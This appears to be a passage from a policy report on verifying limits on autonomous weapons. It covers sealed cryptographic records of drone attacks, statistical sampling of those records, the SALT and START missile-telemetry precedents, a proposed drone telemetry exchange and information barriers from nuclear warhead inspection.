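In the 2013 paper, the inspectorate could request a record only if it had enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. Gubrud added a possible quota of random checks in 2014. Altmann's version allows both random selection and challenges, for instance after a suspiciously fast reaction. The inspectorate would wait until the data no longer mattered to the fighting, which he estimates would take some months and probably not much more than a year. It would then compute the hash of the record it received and compare that hash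 with the one stored in its database.

Gubrud and Altmann also want the state to be able to reveal selected details, but a single hash of the whole record does not allow this, because the inspectorate needs all the data to recompute it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a solution for declarations of nuclear sites, in which an outer layer holds the less sensitive data and a hash of the more sensitive data. For an attack, a state could put the times and signatures in the outer layer and the video in the inner one. Inspectors would open the video only if the outer layer left doubts, and methods from nuclear warhead inspection might let them check some of the data without seeing it.

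### Weapons destroyed in the attack

The original design suits a drone that fires a missile and flies home, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys its recorder and glass box. In Altmann's version, such a drone sends its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station computes and stores both hashes.

The second record is valuable because it comes from a separate device. If the station produces both records, a cheating station could invent the drone's, which removes much of the scheme's protection. The drone could prevent this by signing its data with a key stored in its own chip, provided the state had not extracted the key. It would also have to send the data before losing the link. This is easy over a fibre-optic cable, but a jammed radio drone may be unable to transmit for the last 20 seconds of its flight.

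Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* points out that autonomous weapons can operate where the signal between user and system is lost. The drone's evidence is therefore most likely to be missing in the conditions that give a state most reason to use autonomy. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for self-destructing weapons still need work, which is a serious gap because such drones account for a large share of the attacks in Ukraine.

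### How many records to check

Suppose a state has sealed records of 10,000 attacks, and 100 of them, or 1%, broke the rule. If the inspectorate opens 300 at random and recognises every violation it sees, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^300, or about 95%. As with data-centre traffic, the chance would be almost the same for a million attacks if 1% of them broke the rule.

However, the inspectors may not recognise a false record. If nine out of ten false records pass review, only one record in a thousand is a violation that they would notice, and the chance of noticing at least one among 300 records falls to 1 − (1 − 0.001)^300, or about 26%. They would have to open about 3,000 records to get back to 95%. At four hours each, that would take 12,000 hours, or a year's work for seven or eight people.

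Honest records can also look suspicious. If reviewers wrongly doubt 2% of them, a sample of 300 will contain about six false alarms and three real violations. The inspectorate would therefore need a second stage of investigation, with interviews and requests for more records from the same console, before accusing anyone.

Inspectors can review fewer attacks if they concentrate on the riskiest ones. Suppose the drone's box never received the console's identifier in 2,000 of the 10,000 attacks, and all 100 violations are among these. A sample of 60 from this group then gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one violation as a sample of 300 from the whole list, again assuming that the reviewers recognise violations. A state that knew this would try to spread its false records more evenly.

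### Attacks missing from the records

These figures assume that the forbidden attacks are on the list. A cheating state could leave them off, and the inspectorate would then find nothing even if it opened all 10,000 records. This completeness problem is the most serious objection to the scheme.

Sequence numbers help to expose deleted records, which are a small part of the problem. If each entry in a glass box includes the hash of the previous one, removing entry 212 breaks the link to entry 213. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on audit trails for AI agents, describes such chains as an established way to expose changes to entries written before an intruder took over a system. But a chain cannot reveal an attack that was never recorded, perhaps because someone disconnected the box or the weapon never had one.

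The register of weapons that Gubrud and Altmann propose would make wreckage much more useful, because a recovered attack drone without a registered glass box would be evidence of a violation even if nobody could tell who or what chose its target. The accused state could reply that the enemy had removed the box or assembled the drone from captured parts. A state could also fit its drones with self-destruct charges. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home, so a small unregistered stock would be easy to make, though a factory producing thousands would be harder to hide.

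Counting missiles at a permanent base can reveal unrecorded attacks by large drones, but counting small drones reveals much less. Kallenborn writes that Ukraine and Russia have each built and fielded more than a million drones. If an army has used up 60,000 drones and reports 25,000 attacks, it can say that it lost the other 35,000 to jamming, crashes and enemy fire. Inspectors could hardly show that 600 of those drones were really used in attacks.

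#### Starting from the victims' reports

The people under attack have their own list of attacks, which the attacking state cannot edit. Philippe and his co-authors show how an inspectorate could compare such reports with a sealed declaration. Their example is North Korea, which might be willing to declare all its nuclear sites but not to give the United States a target list. They divide the map into 151,200 points and compute a hash for each one, including the points with no site. A Merkle tree then combines the hashes in pairs, repeatedly, until only one remains. North Korea would publish only this last hash.

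Suppose a toy version has four points, with hashes 4, 7, 2 and 6. Each pair is combined by multiplying the left number by 3 and adding the right. The first pair gives 19, the second gives 12, and together they give 69, which the state publishes. To prove what it declared at the third point, the state reveals that entry, whose hash is 2, along with the numbers 6 and 19. The inspector recomputes 12 and then 69, and learns nothing about the other points. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether it had declared a site there. If it had not declared one, a special inspection would follow.

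The same method could work for attacks. A front 1,000 kilometres long and 20 kilometres deep contains 20,000 one-kilometre squares. Over 24 hours, that gives 480,000 combinations of square and hour. The state would lodge a single 32-byte hash each day. To answer a question about one square and hour, it would reveal that entry and 19 other hashes, about 600 bytes in all. This would also hide the number and times of attacks from anyone who stole the database.

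If 1% of attacks were missing from the declaration and victims reported a random 500 attacks, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one of the 500 was missing. But reports can be wrong. Victims may mistake an artillery shell for a drone or misjudge the time, and a government may invent attacks. If 5% of the reports were wrong, an honest state would appear to have left out about 25 of the 500 attacks, and a state that left out 1% would appear to have left out about 30. Inspectors could not tell the two apart by counting, so they would need physical evidence for each case.

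The scheme produces no data about an attack by an unregistered one-way drone if no witness survives and nobody recovers the wreckage, and this problem has no good solution.

### Records that were false from the start

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered a record since the box sealed it, but the record may already have been false when it was sealed. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) draws a comparison with aviation. Investigators trust a flight recorder because parties other than the airline build it, seal it and control its opening. A crew's logbook can be honest and well protected against changes, but readers still have to trust the crew. The glass box might qualify as a flight recorder if an outside party helped build it, but the camera and console that feed it belong to the state, so their data are closer to a logbook.

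#### Staged video and automated approval

A script at the console can send a valid fire command, but this scheme also requires video of a person's hands on the controls. This makes automated approval harder to hide than in a record of messages alone, because the state would have to reuse old footage, generate false video or pay someone to pretend to operate the controls.

Reused footage is the easiest deception to expose. Philippe and his co-authors include a random number from the inspectorate in each hash, which serves the same purpose as the challenge in attestation. A console could similarly display a fresh number in view of the camera, so that old footage would show the wrong number.

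Generated video is harder to detect, because a program could insert the right number. The program would have to finish before the box sealed the record, but two hands and a joystick are simple to generate. A camera that signs its own images would help, though someone could point it at a screen showing generated video. The inspectorate could also compare the video with duty rosters and interview the operators it shows. These checks make it harder to fake thousands of records, but probably not a few dozen.

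If the state pays a soldier to act the part, the video is genuine and no test of authenticity will expose it.

#### Wrong clocks

Cheap quartz clocks commonly gain or lose one or two seconds a day. After a month in storage, a drone's clock could be off by most of a minute, so an attack that an operator did order might seem to have started before the order. A cheating state could exploit this by setting the drone's clock a minute fast, so that an attack the drone started on its own seemed to come after an approval that was actually given later.

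A change to the design would answer this objection. In the original scheme, the drone receives the console's identifier only after the attack, so the order of events depends on the clocks. The console could instead hash the operator's selection immediately and send the hash before the release. The drone's box could then include the hash in its next sealed entry before allowing the weapon to fire. Since the box could not include a hash that did not yet exist, the order would be clear whatever the clocks showed.

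The inspectorate could also establish roughly when a record was made. Suppose it broadcast a new random number every ten minutes. If a record contained the 14:00 number and the inspectorate received its hash at 15:00, the record must have been made between those times.

### Records lost in war

A state may hand over a hash on time and later report that a missile destroyed the archive holding the data, and such reports will often be true. If a state honestly loses 3% of its records, about nine of every 300 that the inspectorate requests will be missing. A cheating state in the example above would need to report as lost only the three or so forbidden records in the sample.

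The inspectorate could require states to report all lost records before it announces which records it wants. The cheating state would then have to declare all 100 forbidden records lost, since it could not know which ones the inspectorate would draw. But that is only 1% of the total, a believable loss rate for an army at war.

A better reply is to store encrypted copies in a neutral country while the state keeps the key. The state could then no longer blame missing records on the destruction of its archive, and a key is small enough that it could easily keep spare copies. Gubrud, however, saw an advantage in letting encrypted records stay within the state, because nobody else could then try to decrypt them. States would have to choose between keeping the records at home, where they could be deliberately lost, and storing copies abroad, where a rival may eventually read them.

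### Operators who approve without looking

The scheme does not adequately deal with operators who approve every target without judging it, because their records would still contain a real person, command and time. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that a person's presence somewhere in the chain is not enough to preserve human authority. It also requires that operators can reject the software's output and see what shaped it, that difficult cases go to higher levels of review, and that the software cannot trigger an attack directly. Sealed records could provide evidence about the last condition, and about review if the console recorded it. To check whether operators can reject the output and see what shaped it, inspectors would have to examine the console and the training.

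Gubrud and Altmann's scheme records only attacks, and sealing records of refusals too would improve it. Suppose the software is right 98% of the time. An attentive operator who sees 400 cues should refuse about eight, and the chance of seeing no false cues is only about 0.03%. An operator who approved all 400 was therefore almost certainly not checking them, which records of attacks alone would not reveal. The state could respond by telling operators to refuse one cue in 50 at random, so inspectors would also have to judge whether the refusals made sense.

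Airports test their screeners by occasionally inserting a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a bag. A console could do the same with false targets and block the fire command if the operator approved one. This would test the operator's attention much more directly, but few commanders would want false targets on the screen during a battle.

### Prototypes and later criticism

Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still had to develop and test glass boxes, first in simulations and later in hardware trials with the cooperation of states. He also called for a systematic study of cheating. No one seems to have built a working version for a weapon since then. Little criticism of the scheme has been published, perhaps because few people have paid attention to it. Gubrud acknowledged in 2014 that the work "has not received wide recognition". Altmann's own list of the scheme's unsolved problems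 is still the clearest.

Engineers have built some of the parts for civilian purposes. *EmLog* (2017) presents a tamper-resistant logging system for small devices such as wearables and sensors, and measures its performance with three datasets. *Privadome* (2022) describes a prototype for delivery drones. A citizen worried about privacy can ask a passing drone for its audit trail and receive a signed record of how it handled its camera images. Both systems use a protected area of an ARM processor. But Privadome is meant to help "well-intentioned drones" show that they follow the rules, so it does not test what happens when the owner wants to cheat.

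Commercial logging has a similar limitation. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that Amazon's service for protecting cloud records requires customers to trust Amazon, so it doesn't help if Amazon is a party to the dispute. For the same reason, hashes of military records have to leave the state's control quickly.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a closely related scheme for nuclear arms control, called a "Warhead Passport", and argues that modern cryptography lets states enforce treaty rules while preserving secrecy. Warheads are an easier case because an inspector can visit a storage site and compare the declared warheads with those present, whereas an attack is over by the time anyone opens the record.

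Altmann suggests that states could start without a treaty by voluntarily depositing hashes of their recordings with a trusted intermediary, which would later confirm that a recording was authentic. A state accused of an autonomous attack would then have a way to clear itself. This voluntary arrangement would also show how often honest records go missing or contain wrong times, which inspectors would need to know before treating such faults as evidence of cheating.

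### Seals that must last for years

Altmann's inspectorate would open records within about a year, but investigations of a war can begin much later, so the hash must prevent forgery for as long as anyone may want to open the record. According to NIST's *Hash Functions*, a table from the US standards agency, finding two inputs with the same 32-byte SHA-256 hash takes about 2^128 attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts per second would need about ten trillion years. The greater danger is that someone finds a mathematical shortcut that needs far fewer attempts. Philippe and his co-authors recall that researchers produced two PDF documents with the same hash under an older function, SHA-1, many years after experts began to expect it.

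AI has recently made such shortcuts harder to predict. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

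On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027. Two days earlier, NIST (2026) had said it remained confident in the standards but considered it urgent to re-evaluate its projections because of advances in AI.

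Since the algorithms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the findings affect any method that a sealed record would use. The findings do show that a seal should not depend on a single algorithm. The companies say that the weaknesses have always existed, so a method can be unsafe for years before anyone announces it. Moving to the post-quantum standards would not solve this problem, because the seal would keep the same hash function. Those standards replace methods for digital signatures and for agreeing on keys (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*).

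As a precaution, Philippe and his co-authors suggest combining several hash functions, so that the seal holds if at least one of them is secure. Each side could choose a function that it trusts, which matters because some governments may know of weaknesses that others do not. At two 32-byte hashes per record, the hashes for a million records would take up only 64 megabytes.

As a second precaution, the state would renew the seals if doubts arose about the hash function, by hashing its old records again with a newer function and lodging the results. It would have to do this while the old hashes were still reliable, because a state that had already learned to forge them could replace a record and then seal the false version.

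Renewal cannot protect encrypted copies in the same way. If a rival obtains a copy in 2027 and learns to break the cipher in 2035, it can read that copy even if the state has since re-encrypted its own records. Storing encrypted copies abroad therefore exposes a state to future advances in codebreaking, a risk that lodging hashes of well-randomised data probably does not carry.

The boxes would also need new cryptographic algorithms from time to time. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations to keep pace because cryptography is developing faster than they are used to, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) calls agility the real measure of readiness. The need for updates conflicts with a simple glass box whose program never changes. Each update would need the same double signature as a change to the checkpoint's program, and somebody would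 have to install it on thousands of drones in storage.

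## Sharing telemetry: the missile treaties as precedent

A state keeps its sealed records unless an inspectorate asks to see them. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a more open arrangement: each would give the other recordings of the telemetry from test flights of its long-range nuclear missiles. This agreement is the closest precedent for rivals sharing data that their weapons transmit about themselves.

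### What a missile's measurements reveal

A missile under test measures its acceleration, temperatures and when its stages separate. It transmits the results to receivers on land or at sea, as the US State Department's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010) explains. Engineers need these data to judge how well the missile flew. A rival that intercepts them can estimate how much the missile can carry and how many warheads it can deliver.

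Negotiators called the carrying capacity throw-weight. It includes the re-entry vehicles that protect the warheads as they fall through the atmosphere, the mechanism that releases these vehicles, and any decoys. In a simplified case, a missile's last stage burns 80 kilograms of fuel a second and expels it at 2,500 metres per second. Multiplying the two gives a thrust of 200,000 newtons. If the missile's telemetry shows an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared just before the engine stops, its mass is then 200,000 divided by 40, or 5,000 kilograms. Subtracting 1,000 kilograms for the empty stage leaves a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms.

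An analyst needs to know the fuel flow to do this calculation. If the engine burned only 64 kilograms a second, the same acceleration would mean a throw-weight of 3,000 kilograms.

Acceleration also shows when the missile releases its warheads. Many missiles carry several warheads on a dispensing mechanism that has its own small engine and aims and releases them one at a time. If the engine pushes with 4,000 newtons and the loaded mechanism weighs 2,000 kilograms, it accelerates at 2.0 metres per second squared. After it releases a 200-kilogram re-entry vehicle, the same push accelerates it at about 2.2 metres per second squared.

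These measurements corresponded directly to treaty limits. SALT II, which Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, limited the number of warheads on each type of missile. According to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, it also limited the number of releasing manoeuvres in a test, "whether or not a reentry vehicle is actually released". If the limit was ten, a test with ten releases and two further aiming manoeuvres broke it, because the testers had practised delivering twelve warheads.

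### The dispute over encryption

The United States collected Soviet telemetry at listening posts such as the one on Shemya, a remote Alaskan island that The Space Review describes as a major interception site. In early 1979 it lost its posts in Iran, which had watched Soviet missile tests around the clock. The Soviet Union was also making the signals harder to use. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979) reported that the Soviets encrypted some of them with a one-time code, which uses a fresh key each time and is practically unbreakable. They were also developing a capsule that would parachute down with the data on tape, so the missile would not have to transmit it.

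American negotiators had already accepted some encryption. The Soviet Union could hide data on a missile's accuracy, for example, because accuracy had no bearing on the treaty. But a test involved about 50 channels of data, and an official asked Robinson how the United States could be certain that the hidden ones were irrelevant. The official said throw-weight would be hard to determine without the fuel-flow data.

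The two governments also disagreed about whether telemetry mattered for verification. On 22 December 1978 the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, reported that in their talks the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had accepted an obligation in principle but had not withdrawn the Soviet assertion that telemetry was irrelevant to verification (Vance, *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, 1978). The next day Vance told Gromyko that Soviet practice in a test on 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Gromyko did not contradict him, according to Vance's *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978).

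The resulting rule let each side encrypt its telemetry except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance". The rule was weak because a state can hardly prove that telemetry it cannot read contained something relevant. The Soviet Union could always reply that it had hidden only accuracy data.

This weakness mattered when the Soviet Union tested the SS-25, which it described as a modernised version of an older missile. SALT II allowed each side only one new type of land-based long-range missile, and the Soviet Union already had one. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed Soviet arms policy, claimed in *Violating SALT* that the Soviet Union had encrypted more than 90% of the SS-25's test data to hide that the missile was new. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the encryption was one of the violations President Reagan cited when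 he abandoned the treaty in 1986.

Readable telemetry would not have settled every such argument. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critical paper from the period, pointed out that SALT II allowed the volume of a new missile to grow by 5%, while American estimates of existing missiles' volumes were reportedly uncertain by about 10%. It added that even before large-scale encryption began, analysts had needed more than two years to establish the characteristics of the Soviet SS-19 missile.

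### START I: open signals and tapes

START I, which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, removed the argument over relevance. Under Article X, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty*, a state had to broadcast all the telemetry from each test flight. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, send it in a narrow beam or store the data in a capsule. As an exception, each side could encrypt or encapsulate some data on up to eleven flights a year, and a flight on which it did both counted twice.

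After each flight, the state also had to hand over tapes of the broadcast. The US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002) records that the original deadline was 50 days and that the two sides later extended it to 65. Since a tape of unexplained numbers would be useless, the state had to describe how the data were arranged and compressed. It also had to demonstrate the playback equipment and let the other side acquire it.

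The state sharing the telemetry had to name only the measurements that showed acceleration, stage separation and the release of re-entry vehicles. It also had to label the remaining data, but the labels could be just codes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*. The receiving side therefore had the complete recording, but explanations only for the data it needed to check a limit.

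Each state could choose what its missiles measured, which might have let it leave out inconvenient data. The protocol partly prevented this by requiring an acceleration profile for every flight, with at least five values a second and, where possible, an error below 0.1 metres per second squared. In the earlier example, an error of that size would change the estimated throw-weight by only about 12 kilograms. A state with no relevant measurements still had to supply a profile based on its engineers' estimates.

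Each side could check that the tapes it received were authentic by comparing them with broadcasts it had intercepted itself. During re-entry, hot gas around the vehicle blocks its radio signals, so the treaty let states record that part of the flight on board. Where possible, the vehicle still had to broadcast its measurements before and after the blackout, along with some of the data recorded on board. If a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the receiving side could complain, and the testing state had 45 days to explain or send a better copy.

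### New START: a few chosen launches

START I expired in December 2009. Russia wanted to stop sharing telemetry under its successor, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that this dispute was delaying the new treaty. The U.S. and Russian presidents signed New START in April 2010, with a compromise that provided for much narrower telemetry sharing than START I had.

New START also had less use for telemetry. The State Department explained that none of the treaty's limits required it, partly because the treaty did not restrict new types of missile. The method of counting warheads had changed as well. START I had assigned a standard number of warheads to each type of missile, whereas New START counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.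 Inspectors could check that number on site.

The two sides kept a telemetry exchange to promote openness. It covered an equal number of launches by each side, up to five a year, and the launching state chose which ones. Under the treaty's telemetry annex, which the US Defense Department publishes, a state had to leave the signal unencrypted only on launches it was considering for the exchange. On all other launches, it could hide the telemetry by any method.

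The recordings were also less complete, because the annex excluded data from re-entry vehicles. *Agreement Number 1* (2012) of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint commission, describes how each side would demonstrate its playback equipment. Under a second agreement, reached the same day in February, the recordings ended at the command to separate the dispensing mechanism from the last stage, so the recipient could no longer follow the warhead releases that had mattered so much under the earlier treaties.

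In practice the exchange was even smaller, because the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* set it at one launch per side for each year from 2011 to 2018. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, predicted that Russia would share data on ageing missiles and withhold data on its new ones, which the rules allowed.

New START took effect in February 2011, and in February 2021 the two sides agreed to extend it for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Because the telemetry exchange required a joint decision every year, it could not continue while one side refused to participate. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no prospect of a successor, as Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) note in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches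 Us About Military AI*.

### Why rivals could accept it

Each side could already intercept much of the other's telemetry, so exchanging tapes gave away less than it might seem. An American station had probably already recorded the broadcast on any tape the Soviets handed over. Wan and colleagues argue that durable verification arises when adversaries fear undetected cheating and have no other way to discover it. Telemetry only partly fits this account, since the United States could already intercept Soviet broadcasts and sought a rule because encryption was making interception less effective.

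The work was also modest. Long-range missiles are expensive, so states test them rarely, and a few analysts can study every flight. Engineers already recorded the data for their own purposes. Analysts could use physics to relate the measurements to the limits without relying on the owner's claims, because a heavier payload makes a missile accelerate more slowly under the same thrust.

The data came from peacetime tests. A recording could show how a missile performed, but not where a submarine was hiding or what a commander planned to do next. The tests were still good evidence of how missiles would be used in war, because a military would hesitate to rely on a missile to deliver twelve warheads if it had never practised doing so.

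### A design for drones

A telemetry exchange for autonomous systems could follow the same pattern. It would cover only test flights and exercises at declared ranges, and at first only larger systems, such as uncrewed boats and drones that carry missiles. Starting small has precedents. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

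A week before each event, a state would tell the inspectorate how many weapons would take part and what limits they would observe. During the event, each weapon would transmit a short list of values to a receiver that the inspectorate had installed at the range. The list would contain no video, target images or radar data.

| Value transmitted | When | Limit it could help to check | What it would miss |
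|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the declared point, to the nearest 100 metres | Every 10 seconds | Area | Short excursions between readings |
| Autonomous mode on or off | At each change | Duration | A different setting in war |
| Weapon's number and group | Every 10 seconds | Group size | Weapons that do not transmit |
| Operator's signed order; weapon release | At each event | Human authorisation | Whether the operator judged the target |
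| Stop order; end of the attack | At each event | Ability to deactivate | Loss of the link in battle |
| Hash of the software | At start and finish | Links the results to one version | Later updates |

The experience with SALT II is a reason to write such a list into the treaty. If states had to share whatever was "relevant", they would argue about every missing channel. With a fixed list, an inspector only has to check whether the six items are there. As in START I, the state would also have to provide the data's format and units.

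Unlike those under START I, the transmissions could be encrypted to delay disclosure. The receiver would store the unreadable signal, and the state would hand over the key six months later. The state would first have to lodge a hash of the key, because with a one-time code it could otherwise invent a key that turned the stored signal into any figures it liked. The inspectorate would have its own copy of the signal from the day of the event, so the state could not edit the data during the delay.

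The inspectorate, not the state, should choose which events to open. If a state gave notice of 40 exercises in a year, the inspectorate could draw five, New START's annual maximum, at random. The state would have to behave as if any of the 40 might be opened, and could not offer only its oldest machines.

Suppose one of these events was an exercise with 20 drones, under a limit of five kilometres and 30 minutes. At 40 bytes per reading, half an hour of readings from all 20 drones would take about 144,000 bytes, as much as a quarter of a second of the video in the earlier example. The recording might show that drone 7 switched to autonomous mode at 10:04 and released a practice weapon at 10:36, two minutes too late. It would be less exact about the boundary, because a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres between readings. The drone could go 150 metres outside the area and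 return without any reading showing it. Negotiators could allow for that with a small tolerance.

Inspectors would need an independent count to check the size of the group. If the receiver picked up signals from 20 drones but a radar at the range tracked 26, six had flown without transmitting.

If the rule required a human order for every attack, the recording should show a signed order before each release. This would show that the crew and equipment could work that way, but not that they did so in combat, because an army could easily follow the rule during a notified exercise. Testing the stop order is probably a better use of the exchange, because it checks a capability the weapon must have. The recording would show how many seconds passed between the order and the end of the attack, and inspectors could ask for a trial at a difficult moment, such as just before a release.

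### Where the comparison breaks down

A drone's owner can change its behavior by replacing its software the day after the exercise, whereas a missile's throw-weight depends on its engines and structure, which take years to change. Inspectors could use the software hash to identify which version was recorded, but they would need attestation to learn whether the army still used it.

Forbidden behaviour is also much easier to practise secretly with software. SALT II could count simulated warhead releases because the missile had to manoeuvre to simulate them. Software can silently pick targets during a human-flown mission without any extra manoeuvre, so the drone's telemetry looks like that of any other remotely operated flight.

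#### Interception from outside

Rivals could not monitor drone telemetry from a distance the way they did missile telemetry. A missile 200 kilometres up is above the horizon for receivers up to about 1,600 kilometres away, but for a drone at 100 metres the limit is about 36 kilometres. A satellite might pick up a strong signal, but a tester doesn't need to send one, because a drone that flies home can bring its data back on a memory card. START I restricted the Soviet equivalent, the tape capsule, but a ban on bringing data back this way would not work for drones.

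The receiver at the range would replace interception only for events the state had given notice of. If the state also tested elsewhere, other states would probably not pick up the signals. They might detect large exercises by satellite, but a trial of four small drones over a private field looks like ordinary flying.

#### Numbers

The missile exchange covered at most a few dozen flights a year, whereas an army that uses drones by the million may make thousands of test flights. If 1% of them broke a rule, a random sample of 20 would probably include no violations. Analysts could check many more recordings by automating the review, but somebody would still have to install receivers and establish that the list of flights was complete. Limiting the exchange to large systems would make it manageable but would leave out the cheap drones that carry out many attacks.

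#### Help for an opponent

New START could protect the most sensitive part of a missile's flight by ending the recording before the missile released its warheads, which a missile defence would usually have to intercept. A drone's flight cannot be divided this way, because the minutes in which it searches an area and attacks are both what a treaty would limit and what an opponent most wants to study.

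Even a short list of values could reveal how drones space themselves, how they divide an area and what they do when one drops out. An opponent could train software on many such recordings to predict the drones' movements and aim defences accordingly. Less frequent readings would reduce this risk. A drone flying at 30 metres per second can make a half-turn with a radius of 60 metres in about six seconds, so readings ten seconds apart would often miss the shape of the turn.

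The delay would help only if the drones' behaviour had changed in the meantime. But a software update that makes a six-month-old recording safe to release also makes it poor evidence about the current weapon. The exchange would therefore work best for functions that rarely change and reveal little about tactics, such as the timer that ends an attack or the response to a stop order.

#### Many parties

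START I's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* annex prohibited each party from publishing another's data without agreement. The treaty had only five parties even after the Soviet Union broke up, so a state whose data appeared in public would have had few suspects. Armed forces that hesitate to share data even with allies would be less willing to send recordings to a hundred governments, since nobody could tell which one had leaked them. The inspectorate could keep the recordings to itself and report only whether each event had stayed within its limits. The other states would then have to trust its analysts, whereas under START I the Americans and Russians could examine the tapes themselves.

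## Checking secret data without revealing it: methods from nuclear warhead inspection

A state that shares telemetry lets others read its data. Nuclear scientists have spent more than thirty years looking for ways to verify warheads without revealing such data. If a future treaty limits warheads as well as missiles, inspectors will have to confirm that an object in a closed container is a real warhead before its owner takes it apart. They cannot look inside, because the amount and arrangement of the nuclear material are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. An army has a similar problem if it wants to prove, without showing its video or network structure, that a soldier ordered an attack.

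### Information barriers

Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, some of which pass through the walls of a container. A detector can count the gamma rays at each energy, and the resulting spectrum depends on the material, its mass and its shape. The spectrum is therefore good evidence of what is in the container, but it is also secret for the same reason. Glaser and colleagues measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball in 2017 and reduced its spectrum to 12 numbers. States would normally treat even those 12 numbers as highly sensitive if they came from a warhead.

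An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. In a warhead inspection, the host places a container in front of a detector, which sends its signals to a computer in a sealed case. The computer compares them with criteria both sides have agreed on and turns on a green or red light.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two methods for checking whether an object is a nuclear warhead. In the attribute method, the computer checks a few general properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. A lump of plutonium that was never part of a weapon could pass this test. In the template method, the computer compares the object with a warhead that the inspectors believe to be genuine. This can expose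 smaller differences, but somebody has to store the template, which is secret.

#### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, worked on a system for monitoring material from dismantled weapons. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, describes their choices in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The parties first looked for a measurement that could not pick up any secrets, found none, and settled for measuring attributes of the material behind an information barrier. They also decided that inspectors would confirm only that a container held weapons material, without trying to establish whether the object was a warhead.

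In *Verification Is Possible: Lessons From The Trilateral Initiative For Today*, Mayhew (2021) lists three things the device would check: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded a threshold agreed for that facility. Plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it had at least ten times as much of the isotope plutonium-239 as of plutonium-240. Suppose a container holds 3.8 kilograms of plutonium with an isotope ratio of 15 to 1, and the mass threshold is 2 kilograms. The inspector sees three green lights and learns that the ratio is at least 10 and the mass is above 2 kilograms, but not the exact values.

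The prototype was a large box that measured both gamma rays and neutrons and disabled itself if anyone opened it. The two governments ended the initiative before the box was ready. Scientists from their weapons laboratories continued the work and demonstrated the box in 2009, to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. But the IAEA would still have had to confirm that the box's results could be trusted.

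The parties to the initiative had not settled how one of them could check the equipment without making the others distrust it. The final report was therefore too generous in saying that the working group had found no technical problem that would prevent inspections. Shea himself called the question of checking equipment unresolved at a later seminar, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

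#### The UK-Norway Initiative

In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first joint project on warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Each country built an information barrier to a jointly agreed design, using cheap commercial parts. The device showed a green light if it detected cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for plutonium (Høibråten 2011, *NWS and NNWS*). According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, this substitute let the teams discuss every technical problem without spreading knowledge of weapons. A second prototype measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes.

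The teams also rehearsed an inspection in 2009. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state dismantling one of its ten Odin bombs, and Britain played Luvania, which sent inspectors to watch. The hosts used managed access, a set of rules that lets a host protect secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. They covered sensitive objects, escorted the visitors, gave them numbered notepads and kept control of the measuring equipment. The inspectors put seals on containers, photographed the seals and used the information barrier.

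Høibråten concluded that inspectors could follow a weapon through dismantlement with high confidence once the technology had matured, but could not confirm that the object they saw first was the declared bomb. He calls this the "initialisation problem". A dummy containing some cobalt-60 would have produced a green light, and its seals would have stayed intact all the way to the store.

### A device that both sides trust

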